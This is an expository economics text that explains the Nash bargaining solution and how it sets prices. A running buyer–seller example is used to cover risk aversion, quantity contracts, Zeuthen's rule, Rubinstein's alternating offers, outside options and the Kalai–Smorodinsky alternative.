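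Attitudes to risk affect the price even though nobody gambles in the sale, because the talks may fail and the two parties differ in how much of that risk they would accept. Suppose that at a price of 7, each party considers holding out for a price 0.01 better. The buyer would be risking a gain of 3, so would accept a chance of failure of up to about 1 in 300. The cautious seller would accept only about 1 in 600, because the extra money adds only about one part in 600 to the seller's utility. At lower prices, the buyer has more to lose and the seller has less. At a price of 6, both would accept a risk of about 1 in 400, which makes 6 the Nash price.

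Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, write this balance in a general form. If the seller's utility from a gain of $x$ is $u(x)$, and the buyer's utility at the same agreement is $v(x)$, the Nash solution is where

$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = -\frac{v'(x)}{v(x)}.$$

Each side of this equation is the proportional change in a party's utility when a little more money goes to the seller.

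Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the effect of caution is general when the parties divide something without risk. If a more risk-averse person takes a bargainer's place, the other party does better under the Nash solution. To see why, let $u$ be the original seller's utility, with $u(0) = 0$. A more risk-averse seller has a utility of $\varphi(u)$, where $\varphi$ is an increasing function that flattens out as $u$ rises, and we can set $\varphi(0) = 0$. Since $\varphi$ is steeper near zero, its average slope up to any point is greater than its slope at that point, so $\varphi(u)/u > \varphi'(u)$. It follows that

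$$\frac{\varphi'(u)\,u'}{\varphi(u)} < \frac{u'}{u}.$$

At every price, the more cautious seller is less willing to risk losing the deal for a slightly better price. The price at which the buyer and seller are equally willing to take that risk is therefore lower.

In practice, a cautious seller can be hard to tell apart from one with a low weight. The square-root seller maximizes $(p-4)^{1/2}(10-p)$, which gives the same price as a risk-neutral seller with a weight of one third. The result also depends on Nash's assumption that the parties know each other's preferences, since a cautious seller might get a higher price if the buyer believed it was bold.

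Rausser and Simon argue that economists have read too much into the theorem, because it requires one bargainer to be more cautious about every possible gamble. The gambles that matter most are those that could end in no deal or a very bad one. For example, a seller might be indifferent to risk for gains $x$ of up to 1, while beyond that the value of extra money is proportional to $x^{-0.6}$, compared with $x^{-0.5}$ for the square-root seller. This seller is more cautious than the square-root seller about any gamble whose possible prices are all above 5. Yet the Nash price is about 6.45 instead of 6, because this seller is less afraid of ending up with little or nothing. We therefore cannot predict how well someone will bargain from how they choose between good outcomes.

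There is also an exception when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that if an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement, a more cautious party may have to receive better terms before it will sign. Suppose that the seller must fix its price before it knows whether the good will cost 0 or 8 to make, and that each cost is equally likely. The average cost is still 4, so a seller who is indifferent to risk agrees to 7. Now suppose that the seller counts each unit of money lost as heavily as two units gained. At a price of $p$ below 8, its expected utility is

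$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(p - 8) = 1.5p - 8.$$

The seller will not sign at any price below about 5.33. Maximizing $(1.5p - 8)(10 - p)$ gives a price of about 7.67, so in this case the seller's caution raises the price. If the contract could pass the risk to the buyer, for instance by making the buyer cover the actual cost, the seller would no longer need the higher price as compensation.

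### Bargaining over quantity as well

When the parties trade more than one unit, they also have to agree on the quantity. Suppose that $q$ units are worth $12q - q^2$ to the buyer and that each unit costs the seller 4. The buyer might be a shop that earns $12q - q^2$ in revenue by selling $q$ units at $12 - q$ each. Toxvaerd analyses a model of this kind, and the results below are special cases of his formulas.

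If the two bargain over both the quantity $q$ and a total payment $T$, the seller gains $T - 4q$ and the buyer gains $12q - q^2 - T$. Together they gain $8q - q^2$. The payment cancels out, so the efficient quantity does not depend on it, as with Friday's hours of work for Crusoe. The total is largest when $8 - 2q = 0$, so they trade 4 units and gain 16 between them. With equal weights, each gains 8, so the buyer pays 24. Changing the weights changes only the payment, which is $16 + 16a$ when the seller's weight is $a$.

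The payment averages 6 per unit, but the buyer would not choose 4 units if the contract only set a price of 6 per unit. The last small amount the buyer buys is worth $12 - 2q$ per unit, which is 6 when $q = 3$, so the buyer would stop at 3 units. To reach 4, the contract has to either specify the quantity or charge less for extra units. One option is a two-part tariff, which is a fixed fee plus a price per unit. If the seller charges a fee of 8 and then 4 per unit, the buyer chooses 4 units and pays 24 in total.

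So the commodity's price could be either the average of 6 that the buyer pays per unit or the 4 that an additional unit costs. The competitive price is also 4, because if both parties took the price as given, the seller would supply any quantity at 4 and nothing below it, and the buyer would want 4 units at that price. Under Nash's solution, the two trade the competitive quantity, but the buyer pays 8 more in total than at the competitive price.

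The negotiated price also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Kalinowski (2015), in *Price Discount for the Increased Order as a Cooperative Game*, studied a seller that already charges a price it has chosen and offers a discount for a larger order. In his example, the negotiated price is 90 if failure means no trade. If failure means a return to the seller's old price of 100, the negotiated price is 92.50, because the seller then earns more without a deal. The parties trade the same quantity in both cases.

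### Bargaining over the unit price only

Many contracts fix a price per unit and leave the buyer free to decide how much to order. At a unit price of $w$, the buyer orders until another unit would be worth no more than it costs:

$$12 - 2q = w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{12 - w}{2}.$$

The buyer then gains $(12-w)^2/4$ and the seller gains $(w-4)(12-w)/2$. With equal weights, the two choose $w$ to maximize the product of these gains, which is proportional to $(w-4)(12-w)^3$. The best price satisfies

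$$\frac{1}{w-4} = \frac{3}{12-w},$$

and is therefore 6. The buyer orders 3 units and gains 9, and the seller gains 6. Their joint gain is 15 instead of 16.

The parties have equal weights but do not gain equally, because a price cut costs the seller less than it benefits the buyer. If the price falls by 0.01 from 6, the buyer saves 0.03 on 3 units. The seller loses that 0.03 but recovers a third of it from the buyer's larger order, for a net loss of 0.02. As Nash's rule requires, these changes are the same fraction of each party's total gain, which is 9 for the buyer and 6 for the seller.

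If the seller can dictate the unit price, it maximizes its own gain, $(w-4)(12-w)/2$, by charging 8. The buyer then orders only 2 units. The seller gains 8 and the buyer 4, so the joint gain falls to 12. Economists call this problem double marginalization when the buyer is a firm that resells the good, because each firm adds its own margin and reduces the quantity further. If the buyer here is a shop, its customers pay 10 per unit, compared with 9 when the two firms bargain over the unit price and 8 when they also bargain over quantity.

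A seller with complete power over the contract would instead offer 4 units for a payment just under 32 and refuse to sell any other quantity. The buyer would gain almost nothing from accepting but would do no better by refusing. Toxvaerd credits the economist Fouraker with first noting, in 1957, that a truly dominant firm would make such an offer. A firm that only names a price leaves the buyer some power, because the buyer can respond by ordering less.

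| Arrangement | Units | Price per unit | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain over quantity and total payment | 4 | 6 on average | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Bargain over unit price, buyer chooses quantity | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Seller dictates unit price, buyer chooses quantity | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Seller makes an all-or-nothing offer | 4 | 8 on average | 16 | 0 | 16 |
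| Both take the price as given | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The seller gains 8 by dictating a unit price, which is no more than it gains as an equal partner in the first arrangement. We therefore can't judge a seller's power from its profit or price alone without knowing what kind of contract it uses.

If the seller's weight is $a$, bargaining over the unit price leads to a price of $4 + 4a$, a quantity of $4 - 2a$ and a joint gain of $16 - 4a^2$. In this example, a more powerful buyer (a smaller $a$) means a lower price, more trade and a larger joint gain. Economists call this countervailing power, a term from John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued in 1952 that strong buyers could restrain strong sellers and might pass on some of the benefit to consumers.

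### When the seller's costs rise with quantity

The benefit of a stronger buyer depends on the seller's costs. So far, each unit has cost 4, however many the seller makes. Suppose instead that $q$ units cost $4q + q^2$, so that each additional unit costs more than the last. The joint gain is now largest when the value of an extra unit, $12 - 2q$, equals its cost, $4 + 2q$. This happens at 2 units, where the gain is 8. The competitive price is also 8, since at that price the buyer wants to buy 2 units and the seller wants to sell 2.

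Suppose again that the buyer and seller bargain over a unit price with equal weights and the buyer chooses the quantity. At a price of $12 - 2q$, the buyer orders $q$ units and gains $q^2$, while the seller gains $8q - 3q^2$. The product of the gains, $8q^3 - 3q^4$, is largest at $q = 2$. The price is then 8, and no possible gain from trade is lost. The price and quantity are the same if the seller chooses the quantity, because in this example the buyer's value for an extra unit falls exactly as fast as the seller's cost rises.

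Such a balance exists more generally. Suppose that the value of an extra unit falls by $2b$ for each unit traded, while its cost rises by $2d$. Toxvaerd shows that bargaining over the unit price then leads to the jointly best quantity when the buyer's weight is

$$\frac{b}{b+d}.$$

In the last example, both $b$ and $d$ are 1, so this weight is one half. In the earlier example, $d$ is 0, and only a buyer with all the power would avoid waste. Demirer and Rubens (2025) prove a similar result in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power* without assuming that the value and cost of an extra unit follow straight lines.

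These results also undermine a common textbook account of bilateral monopoly. Toxvaerd cites a 1989 count of at least a dozen textbooks that predict a compromise between the price and quantity the seller would dictate and those the buyer would dictate. In the example with rising costs, the seller would dictate a price of about 9.33 and the buyer about 6.67, and either way they would trade only 1.33 units. The halfway point is a price of 8 with 1.33 units, but at that price both want to trade 2.

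If the buyer's weight is more than one half in this example, the outcome depends on who chooses the quantity. At a weight of three quarters, the unit price falls to about 7.33 whoever chooses, but a buyer would order 2.33 units and a seller would supply only 1.67. So when the seller chooses, a strong buyer can reduce trade below the best level for the pair by pushing the price down.

Demirer and Rubens argue that we should usually expect the smaller of these two quantities. At 2.33 units, the seller's last units cost about 8.67 each to make but sell for only 7.33. They assume neither party will trade at a loss on its last units. If the seller is a union, for example, such a loss would mean that some members work for less than they would normally accept and the others have to compensate them. They acknowledge, however, that a seller can lose money on its last units and still make a profit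 overall. A single firm might well accept that. Toxvaerd does not exclude such outcomes and points out that consumers may benefit from the extra output.

### Which contracts resemble which case

Labour economists usually assume that a firm and a union bargain over the wage and the firm then decides how many people to employ. This "right to manage" matches the case where the buyer chooses the quantity. If the union also negotiated over the number of jobs, as in Ian McDonald and Robert Solow's 1981 model, the two sides could reach the jointly best outcome.

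In some farm contracts, the seller instead controls the quantity, because the buyer has to take whatever the seller produces. Demirer and Rubens cite a deal in which Proseeds Marketing agreed to buy, at a fixed price, all the grass seed that the Peace River Seed Co-operative produced over two years. Some electricity contracts also commit the buyer to taking all of a power plant's output.

Franchise agreements that combine a fixed fee with a charge for supplies can come close to the efficient case if the charge is near the cost of the supplies. Merging the two firms would have a similar effect on the quantity, since the merged firm would have no internal price to bargain over. But Collard-Wexler describes contracts with a simple price per unit as "the norm in practice".

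This is puzzling, because both parties could do better. In the example with a constant cost of 4, bargaining over a unit price gives the buyer 9 and the seller 6. If they traded 4 units for 22.50 instead, the buyer would gain 9.50 and the seller 6.50. But the buyer would not want to renegotiate from scratch, because an equal split of the larger total gain would give it only 8. Demirer and Rubens study the consequences of unit prices and largely leave open why firms use them.

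Their approach can indicate which side's power is likely to reduce trade in a particular market. They calculate that a construction workers' union and an employer in the United States would reach the jointly best level of employment if the employer's weight were 0.42. The corresponding weight for buyers of Chinese tobacco is 0.92. A farmers' cooperative that bargained over the price would therefore probably reduce output unless buyers had nearly all the power.

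Demirer and Rubens studied coal that Texas power plants bought between 2005 and 2014. The plants had more bargaining power than the mines on average, but usually not enough to stop the mines' margins from reducing trade. Demirer and Rubens attribute 74.9% of the lost output to the mines' power as sellers and the rest to the plants' power as buyers. Collard-Wexler praises the data but questions how far the plants' ability to switch suppliers held prices down. That ability would affect what a plant could expect if its talks with a mine failed, and so how much of the price was due to its bargaining weight.

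## Why would self-interested bargainers reach this price?

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not how two people reach it. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) identifies this as the drawback of the axiomatic method. To forecast a price, we need a procedure in which both parties pursue only their own interests and still trade at the Nash price.

Nash wrote in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) that axioms and models of negotiation are complementary, because each "helps to justify and clarify the other". Economists call the search for such models the Nash program. The models also suggest where the disagreement payoffs and the bargaining weight in the price formula come from.

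### Zeuthen's rule

Zeuthen proposed the oldest of these procedures in 1930, twenty years before Nash's solution. He considered two parties who had made incompatible offers and asked which would give way. Suppose the seller asks for 9 and the buyer offers 6. If the seller accepts 6, it gains 2 for certain. If it insists on 9, it gains 5 if the buyer gives in and nothing if the buyer walks away. Insisting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the deal is below 60%, since a 40% chance of gaining 5 is worth 2. The buyer would gain 1 by accepting 9 and 4 if the seller accepted 6, so it will insist as long as the risk is below 75%.

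Under Zeuthen's rule, the party less willing to risk disagreement makes the next concession. Here that is the seller. It only has to lower its price until the buyer becomes the less willing party, and it does not have to accept 6.

Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, write out the rule for any price the seller asks, $A$, and any price the buyer bids, $B$. If $u_s$ and $u_b$ are the two parties' utilities, with zero for no deal, the greatest risks they will bear are

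$$\frac{u_s(A) - u_s(B)}{u_s(A)} \quad\text{for the seller and}\quad \frac{u_b(B) - u_b(A)}{u_b(B)} \quad\text{for the buyer.}$$

The seller's number is larger exactly when

$$u_s(A)\,u_b(A) > u_s(B)\,u_b(B).$$

The party whose offer has the smaller Nash product therefore has to concede. In the example, the product is 5 × 1 = 5 at the seller's price and 2 × 4 = 8 at the buyer's, so the seller has to concede. It can make its offer's product the larger one by asking for a price just below 8. If it asks for 7.90, the product is 8.19, and the buyer then has to offer more than 6.10. As long as neither concedes much more than necessary, the product keeps rising until the offers meet at a price of 7, where it is largest.

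In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1956) translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showed that it implies the same settlement as Nash's solution. Bishop (1964) describes this result in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*. A cautious seller gets a lower price under Zeuthen's rule too, because it has to concede sooner.

It is less clear why rational people would follow the rule. Dias and Vetschera point out that each party worries that the other will walk away but never considers doing so itself. Each also treats its own offer as final when it calculates the risk, even though both later make further concessions.

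In the revised version, a party leaves only if a better opportunity turns up elsewhere, and each expects the talks to end somewhere between the two current offers. A confident party expects the result to be closer to its own offer. If both are equally confident, the process still leads to the Nash solution. If the seller puts twice as much weight on its own offer as the buyer puts on its own, the seller's bargaining weight is two thirds and the price is 8. This explains the bargaining weight as relative confidence, but confidence is close to the "obstinacy" that Böhm-Bawerk listed among the causes of a price. The revised theory is an improvement only if we can measure confidence before the talks begin.

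### Nash's demand game

In Nash's own model, the seller and the buyer each move only once. They write down the gain they demand, at the same time and without consulting each other. If the two demands add up to no more than the surplus, both parties get what they demanded, and otherwise there is no deal.

A pair of demands is an equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing only its own demand. If the seller demands 5, the buyer should demand 1, since asking for more would prevent a deal and asking for less would give up money. Likewise, if the buyer demands 1, the seller should demand 5. The same reasoning applies to 3 and 3, or to 0.50 and 5.50, so every efficient split of the surplus is an equilibrium. The game therefore seems to leave the price indeterminate, as in Edgeworth's analysis.

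Some equilibria are wasteful, too. If both parties demand the whole 6, neither can gain by changing its demand alone. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) describes others in which the parties choose their demands at random. For example, each may demand either 30% or 70% of the surplus, and in equilibrium their demands are incompatible about a third of the time.

Nash's remedy was to make the parties slightly unsure about which demands are feasible. Suppose the chance of a deal falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over a narrow range as the total demand approaches 6. The seller is demanding 5 and the buyer 1, and each considers asking for 0.01 more. The extra risk of losing the deal is the same whoever asks, because it depends only on the total. But an extra 0.01 adds one part in 500 to the seller's gain and one part in 100 to the buyer's. If the extra risk is 1 in 500, the seller is content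 but the buyer should demand more. If it is 1 in 100, the buyer is content but the seller should demand less. Both can be content only if their demands are equal.

The argument also works when the feasible set is not a triangle. Let $\pi(u_1, u_2)$ be the chance that demands of $u_1$ and $u_2$ are feasible. The seller chooses $u_1$ to maximize $u_1 \pi$, and the buyer chooses $u_2$ to maximize $u_2 \pi$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

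$$\frac{1}{u_1} = -\frac{1}{\pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial u_1}, \qquad \frac{1}{u_2} = -\frac{1}{\pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial u_2}.$$

Together these imply that, at the equilibrium demands, the curve along which $\pi$ is constant has the same slope as the curve along which the product $u_1 u_2$ is constant. The demands therefore have the largest product of all those equally likely to succeed. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands in every equilibrium with some chance of a deal move towards the point on the edge of the feasible set with the largest Nash product. Both parties demanding everything remains an equilibrium, because no small change by one party makes a deal possible.

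But the chance of a deal has to start falling gradually. Suppose a deal is certain up to a total demand of 5.90, and its chance then falls in a straight line to zero at 6.10. Nearly every division of 5.90 is an equilibrium, because the risk of losing the deal rises steeply as soon as either party asks for more. Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) note in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* that a later refinement of Nash's test, called H-essential equilibrium, likewise depends on the class of penalty functions one allows.

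Rasmusen derives an equal split more simply. In his model, each party chooses how tough to be, and toughness increases its share of any deal but makes a deal less likely. The party with the larger share has more to lose if the talks fail, so it has less reason to be tough. The only equilibrium is an equal split. In his simplest example the talks fail half the time, but the split stays equal in variants where failure is very unlikely.

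He also describes a 2019 model by Bastianello and LiCalzi in which a mediator proposes the division that both parties are most likely to accept. Suppose the seller's chance of accepting a gain of $g$ is $g/6$ and the buyer's chance is, independently, $(6-g)/6$. The chance that both accept is then $g(6-g)/36$, so the mediator has a reason to maximize the product of the gains, which is largest at a price of 7.

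### Threats that change the disagreement point

In the demand game, the disagreement payoffs are fixed in advance. Nash also considered parties who can choose what they will do to each other if the talks fail. Each party first makes a binding threat, and the two threats determine the disagreement payoffs. The parties then play the demand game.

If both parties care only about average money gains, the seller's gain in the 4-and-10 example is

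$$3 + \frac{d_s - d_b}{2}.$$

The seller therefore wants a threat that would hurt the buyer more than it hurts the seller. Suppose the seller can threaten to help one of the buyer's competitors, which would cost the seller 1 and the buyer 3. Then $d_s = -1$ and $d_b = -3$, and the price rises from 7 to 8 even though the seller never carries out the threat. The choice of threats is a game that resembles poker, since anything that helps one party harms the other. Nash proved that this game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

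The threats must be binding. Once the talks have failed, the seller would rather not spend 1 to harm the buyer, so the buyer can ignore the threat unless the seller cannot back out. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that real bargainers find such commitments very hard to make. In 1982, Vincent Crawford studied commitments that a party can abandon for an uncertain penalty, and found that the talks may end in deadlock. A larger penalty does not necessarily reduce that danger.

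### Taking turns to make offers

In most negotiations, a party can respond to a bad offer with a better one. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is the standard model of such talks. The parties take turns proposing a price. The other party can accept, which ends the talks, or refuse and make a counteroffer one round later. Each party values a gain made one round from now at only a fraction $\delta$ of the same gain today. This fraction is called the party's discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient party.

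Rubinstein considers only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each party would want to carry out its threats if the occasion arose. Without this condition, the seller could announce that it will never accept less than 9, and the buyer's best reply would be to pay 9.

Osborne's lecture slides *ECO2030* (2018) build up the model from shorter games. If there is only one round and the seller makes the offer, the buyer gains nothing by refusing, so the price is 10. If the buyer can make one counteroffer and delay doesn't reduce the value of a gain, the buyer can refuse any offer and then offer 4. If delay does reduce that value, with $\delta = 0.9$ for both parties, the buyer could gain 6 by waiting for the second round, which is worth 5.40 today. The seller therefore immediately offers a price of 4.60, which gives the buyer 5.40 and the seller 0.60.

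These short games depend heavily on who makes the last offer. Rubinstein removed this advantage by allowing the talks to go on for ever. Every time the seller makes an offer, its position is then the same as it was at the start. Suppose that a party always gains $x$ when it is the one proposing. Its opponent can refuse, become the proposer and gain $x$ a round later, which is worth $\delta x$ today. The proposer has to give the opponent at least $\delta x$ and has no reason to give more, so

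$$x + \delta x = 6, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x = \frac{6}{1+\delta}.$$

The proposer's share of the surplus is $1/(1+\delta)$. If $\delta = 0.9$, the price is about 7.16 when the seller makes the first offer and 6.84 when the buyer does. If $\delta = 0.99$, the prices are about 7.02 and 6.98. As the rounds become shorter, $\delta$ approaches 1, the advantage of going first shrinks toward zero, and the price approaches 7.

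This argument assumed that a proposer always gains the same amount. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1984 that no other outcome is possible. Let $M$ be the most that a proposer gains in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and let $m$ be the least. A party that refuses an offer can get at most $M$ in the next round, so it will accept anything worth more than $\delta M$ now. The proposer can therefore be sure of about $6 - \delta M$, which means that $m \geq 6 - \delta M$. A party that refuses can also count on at least $m$ in the next round, so the proposer cannot get more than $6 - \delta m$, and $M \leq 6 - \delta m$. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

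$$M - m \leq \delta\,(M - m).$$

Since $\delta$ is less than 1, $M$ and $m$ must be equal. The other party accepts the first offer, so no delay occurs, but the price still depends on how much value the parties would lose if there were a delay.

### When one party is more impatient

Suppose now that the seller's discount factor is $\delta_s$ and the buyer's is $\delta_b$. The same reasoning gives a seller who makes the first offer a gain of

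$$6 \times \frac{1 - \delta_b}{1 - \delta_s\delta_b}.$$

If a round of delay costs the seller 1% of its gain and the buyer 2%, the seller gains about 4.03 and the price is 8.03. With very short rounds, what matters is each party's discount rate, which is the rate at which a gain loses value with time. If these rates are $r_s$ and $r_b$, the seller's share of the surplus approaches

$$\frac{r_b}{r_s + r_b}.$$

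A buyer who is twice as impatient as the seller therefore pays 8, which is the weighted Nash solution with a weight of two thirds for the seller. In this model, a bargaining weight might reflect the two sides' relative patience. This makes the weight testable, because we may be able to estimate a firm's discount rate from the interest it pays on loans, instead of inferring the weight from the price we want to explain.

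The result depends on how delay hurts the parties. So far, delay has reduced each party's gain by a fraction. Suppose instead that each round costs the seller a fixed 0.01 and the buyer a fixed 0.02, perhaps in lawyers' fees. Rubinstein showed that a seller who makes the first offer then gets the whole surplus, at a price of 10. If the buyer goes first, the price is 9.99. The party with the lower cost can outlast the other, however small the difference. If the costs are equal and small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties agree only after rejecting offers and losing time.

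### Impatience and the fear of breakdown

Parties may also hurry to agree because they fear the talks will collapse. The seller's business might fail, for example, or a new law might forbid the sale. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare this motive with impatience and show how each leads to a version of Nash's solution.

Suppose that neither party minds delay, but that after every refusal there is a chance $k$ that the talks end for good and leave both with nothing. Let $S$ and $B$ be the utilities that the seller and the buyer get from their own proposals. A seller who refuses an offer has a chance of $1-k$ of making its own proposal, so the buyer has to offer it $(1-k)S$. Similarly, the seller has to offer the buyer $(1-k)B$. The Nash product is therefore the same at both proposals, since it is $S \times (1-k)B$ at the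 seller's and $(1-k)S \times B$ at the buyer's.

The two proposals therefore lie on either side of the agreement with the largest product, and both approach it as $k$ shrinks. For the cautious buyer, whose utility is the square root of the money gained, the Nash price is 8. With a 10% chance of breakdown, the seller proposes about 8.21 and the buyer about 7.79. With a 1% chance, the proposals are about 8.02 and 7.98. Fear of breakdown thus leads to Nash's symmetric solution, where utilities measure attitudes to risk and the disagreement payoffs are what the parties would have after a breakdown.

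When the parties settle because they are impatient, the right disagreement payoffs are instead what they receive while they continue to disagree. In wage talks during a strike, for example, these are the workers' and the firm's incomes during the strike. The utilities must also measure attitudes to time instead of risk. In the 4-and-10 example, a buyer who is twice as impatient as the seller ranks every combination of gain and delay in the same order as a buyer who is only as impatient as the seller but whose utility is the square root of its gain. We can therefore describe the price of 8 either as a weighted solution or as a symmetric one with different utilities. The cautious buyer also pays 8 because its utility is the same square root.

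Often both motives are present. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues suppose that breakdowns occur at a rate $\lambda$ and would leave party $i$ with a payoff of $b_i$. When offers follow each other quickly, the parties reach the weighted Nash solution with

$$\text{weights proportional to } \frac{1}{\lambda + r_i} \quad\text{and disagreement payoffs}\quad \frac{\lambda\, b_i}{\lambda + r_i}.$$

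Suppose the seller's discount rate is 5% a year, the buyer's is 20%, and both would get nothing if negotiations broke down. With no risk of breakdown, the price is 8.80. If the risk is 0.1 a year, the price is 8, and if it is 1 a year, the price is 7.20. Both parties face the same risk of breakdown, so the greater it is, the less their difference in patience affects the price.

### Offers from elsewhere

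Neither kind of disagreement payoff is the same as an outside option, which a party gets by deliberately leaving the talks. Suppose the seller has a standing offer of 6 from somebody else. If we treat the resulting gain of 2 as its disagreement payoff, the price formula gives

$$4 + 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 2) = 8.$$

The seller in Rubinstein's model was already going to get 7, so leaving to take 6 elsewhere would be foolish. The buyer knows this and can ignore any threat to leave, so the price stays at 7.

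The result changes if the other offer is 8. The seller would now rather leave than accept 7, so the buyer has to match the outside offer. The buyer does not have to pay more, because once the offer is matched, the seller gains nothing by leaving. The price is therefore 8, whereas the formula with a disagreement payoff of 4 would give 9. According to the outside-option principle, a party's alternative affects the price only if it is better than what the party would get without it, and in that case the party gets exactly the value of the alternative.

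| Price the seller could get elsewhere | Nash price if this sets the disagreement payoff | Price if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.50 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 8.50 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | 9.50 | 9 |

Osborne derives the principle by letting a party who has just received an offer accept it, refuse it and keep bargaining, or leave. The seller's outside option then affects the price only if the seller would choose to use it. He contrasts this with a breakdown that neither party controls. An increase in the seller's breakdown payoff always raises the price, because every refusal might lead to a breakdown.

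So the same standing offer of 6 can lead to different prices. If the parties want to agree quickly because time is valuable, the price is 7. If they fear that talks will break down and the seller will sell to the other buyer for 6, the price is 8. Applying Nash's solution therefore requires knowing what would happen during a dispute, as well as what the parties could do instead of trading with each other. In wage talks, a worker's strike pay belongs in the disagreement payoff, while a job at another firm is usually an outside option.

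*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) reports that economists had often "naively" used outside options as disagreement payoffs, and that a laboratory test favoured the strategic analysis.

The principle also makes Böhm-Bawerk's account of rival buyers more precise. If the price would be 7 without a rival, a rival who would pay up to 6 narrows the range of possible prices but leaves the price at 7, while one who would pay up to 8 raises it, but only to 8.

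### Where the procedures stop giving one answer

Rubinstein's result requires prices that the parties can adjust by very small amounts. Suppose prices must be multiples of 0.50 and $\delta = 0.95$. Any such price from 4 to 10 can then be an equilibrium. For example, suppose both parties expect to trade at 9. If the buyer offers 8.50, the seller does better to refuse and sell at 9 in the next round, because the delay costs it 0.25 and the higher price gains it 0.50. If prices could change by 0.01, the buyer could offer 8.99, and the seller would accept.

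This problem gets worse as the rounds become shorter, which is the case in which the model leads to Nash's solution. A party with a discount rate of 5% a year loses less than a tenth of a cent by waiting a day for a gain of 6 dollars. The gain would have to be about 73 dollars for a day's delay to cost a whole cent. In the 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues judge that people usually measure money more finely than they measure the cost of delay, in which case the result still holds. That assumption seems less safe for two firms that calculate interest by computer.

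Suppose two joint owners and a buyer take turns proposing a division, and all three must consent. Shaked showed that if $\delta$ is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium, even when money is perfectly divisible. Anyone who tries to get more than their agreed share must leave at least one of the others with less than half of the surplus. That person refuses, because all three now expect the refuser to receive everything in the next round.

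Only one equilibrium has each party always making the same offer and applying the same test to the offers it receives, whatever has happened before. If the parties are very patient, each gets a third of the surplus in this equilibrium, so the owners together gain 4 and the price is 8. This matches Kalai's result for two joint owners, but Osborne doubts whether it is clearly the right equilibrium to select. The parties would have to learn nothing from how the others have acted. Even if a seller had demanded 9 ten times in a row, the buyer would still have to expect a demand of 7.

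The outside-option principle depends on when a party may leave. In Osborne's version, the seller can leave only after hearing an offer from the buyer, so the buyer can always make a last offer to keep the seller from leaving. In Shaked's version, the parties negotiate by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses an offer, so the seller can present its own price as final. The buyer believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so there is no longer a single equilibrium price.

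The price is also harder to predict when the outside option is itself a negotiation. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can approach either of two buyers. In the 4-and-10 example with a rival who would pay 8, the principle predicts a price of 8. But when everyone is very patient, the model has subgame-perfect equilibria at every price from 7 to 10. In some of the model's equilibria, the good goes to the buyer who values it less, or trade is delayed. Abreu and Manea recover the principle by adding two conditions. A buyer's relative chance of trading must not rise sharply after talks with that buyer fail, and the seller must never approach a buyer hoping that the talks will fail. Both conditions are plausible, but self-interest alone does not imply them.

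A similar problem arises when the parties can affect each other's income during the dispute, as when a union decides each week whether to strike. Busch and Wen (1995) show in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that alternating offers can then have several equilibria, because the payoffs during a disagreement depend on a game the parties play while bargaining.

In 1984, Hervé Moulin designed a procedure that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rather than Nash's. Each party bids a probability, and the higher bidder makes the first proposal. If the other party refuses, it makes a counterproposal. If the higher bidder accepts the counterproposal, a lottery puts it into effect with the probability that the higher bidder named, and otherwise there is no deal. Binmore and colleagues question in their survey whether such an auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense. Offers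 and counteroffers are much closer to what people do in a street market, so Nash's solution has the better claim as a forecast of haggling.

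## Which assumptions are disputed, and what prices do rival solutions give?

Offers and counteroffers often lead to Nash's solution, but his axioms still have critics. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa questioned independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1957, and it remains the most disputed axiom. Other critics would drop independence of the utility scale, or object to describing a negotiation by utilities alone. These disputes matter for prices because different axioms can lead to a different division of the surplus.

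### A buyer with limited cash

Suppose the buyer in the 4-and-10 example has only 8 in cash and cannot borrow. The good is still worth 10 to the buyer, but prices above 8 are impossible. The Nash price stays at 7, as it does when the government bans prices above 8.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives a lower price. Under this rule, each party receives the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. If the buyer has only 8 to spend, the seller can gain at most 4 and the buyer at most 6. If each receives a fraction $k$ of its maximum, then $4k + 6k = 6$, so $k = 0.6$. The seller gains 2.40 and the buyer 3.60, at a price of 6.40.

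| Buyer's cash | Nash price | Kalai–Smorodinsky price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 6.73 |
| 8 | 7 | 6.40 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.86 |

Under Nash's rule, the buyer's cash doesn't affect the price unless it falls below 7, in which case the buyer has to spend all of it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the price is lower whenever the buyer has less than 10.

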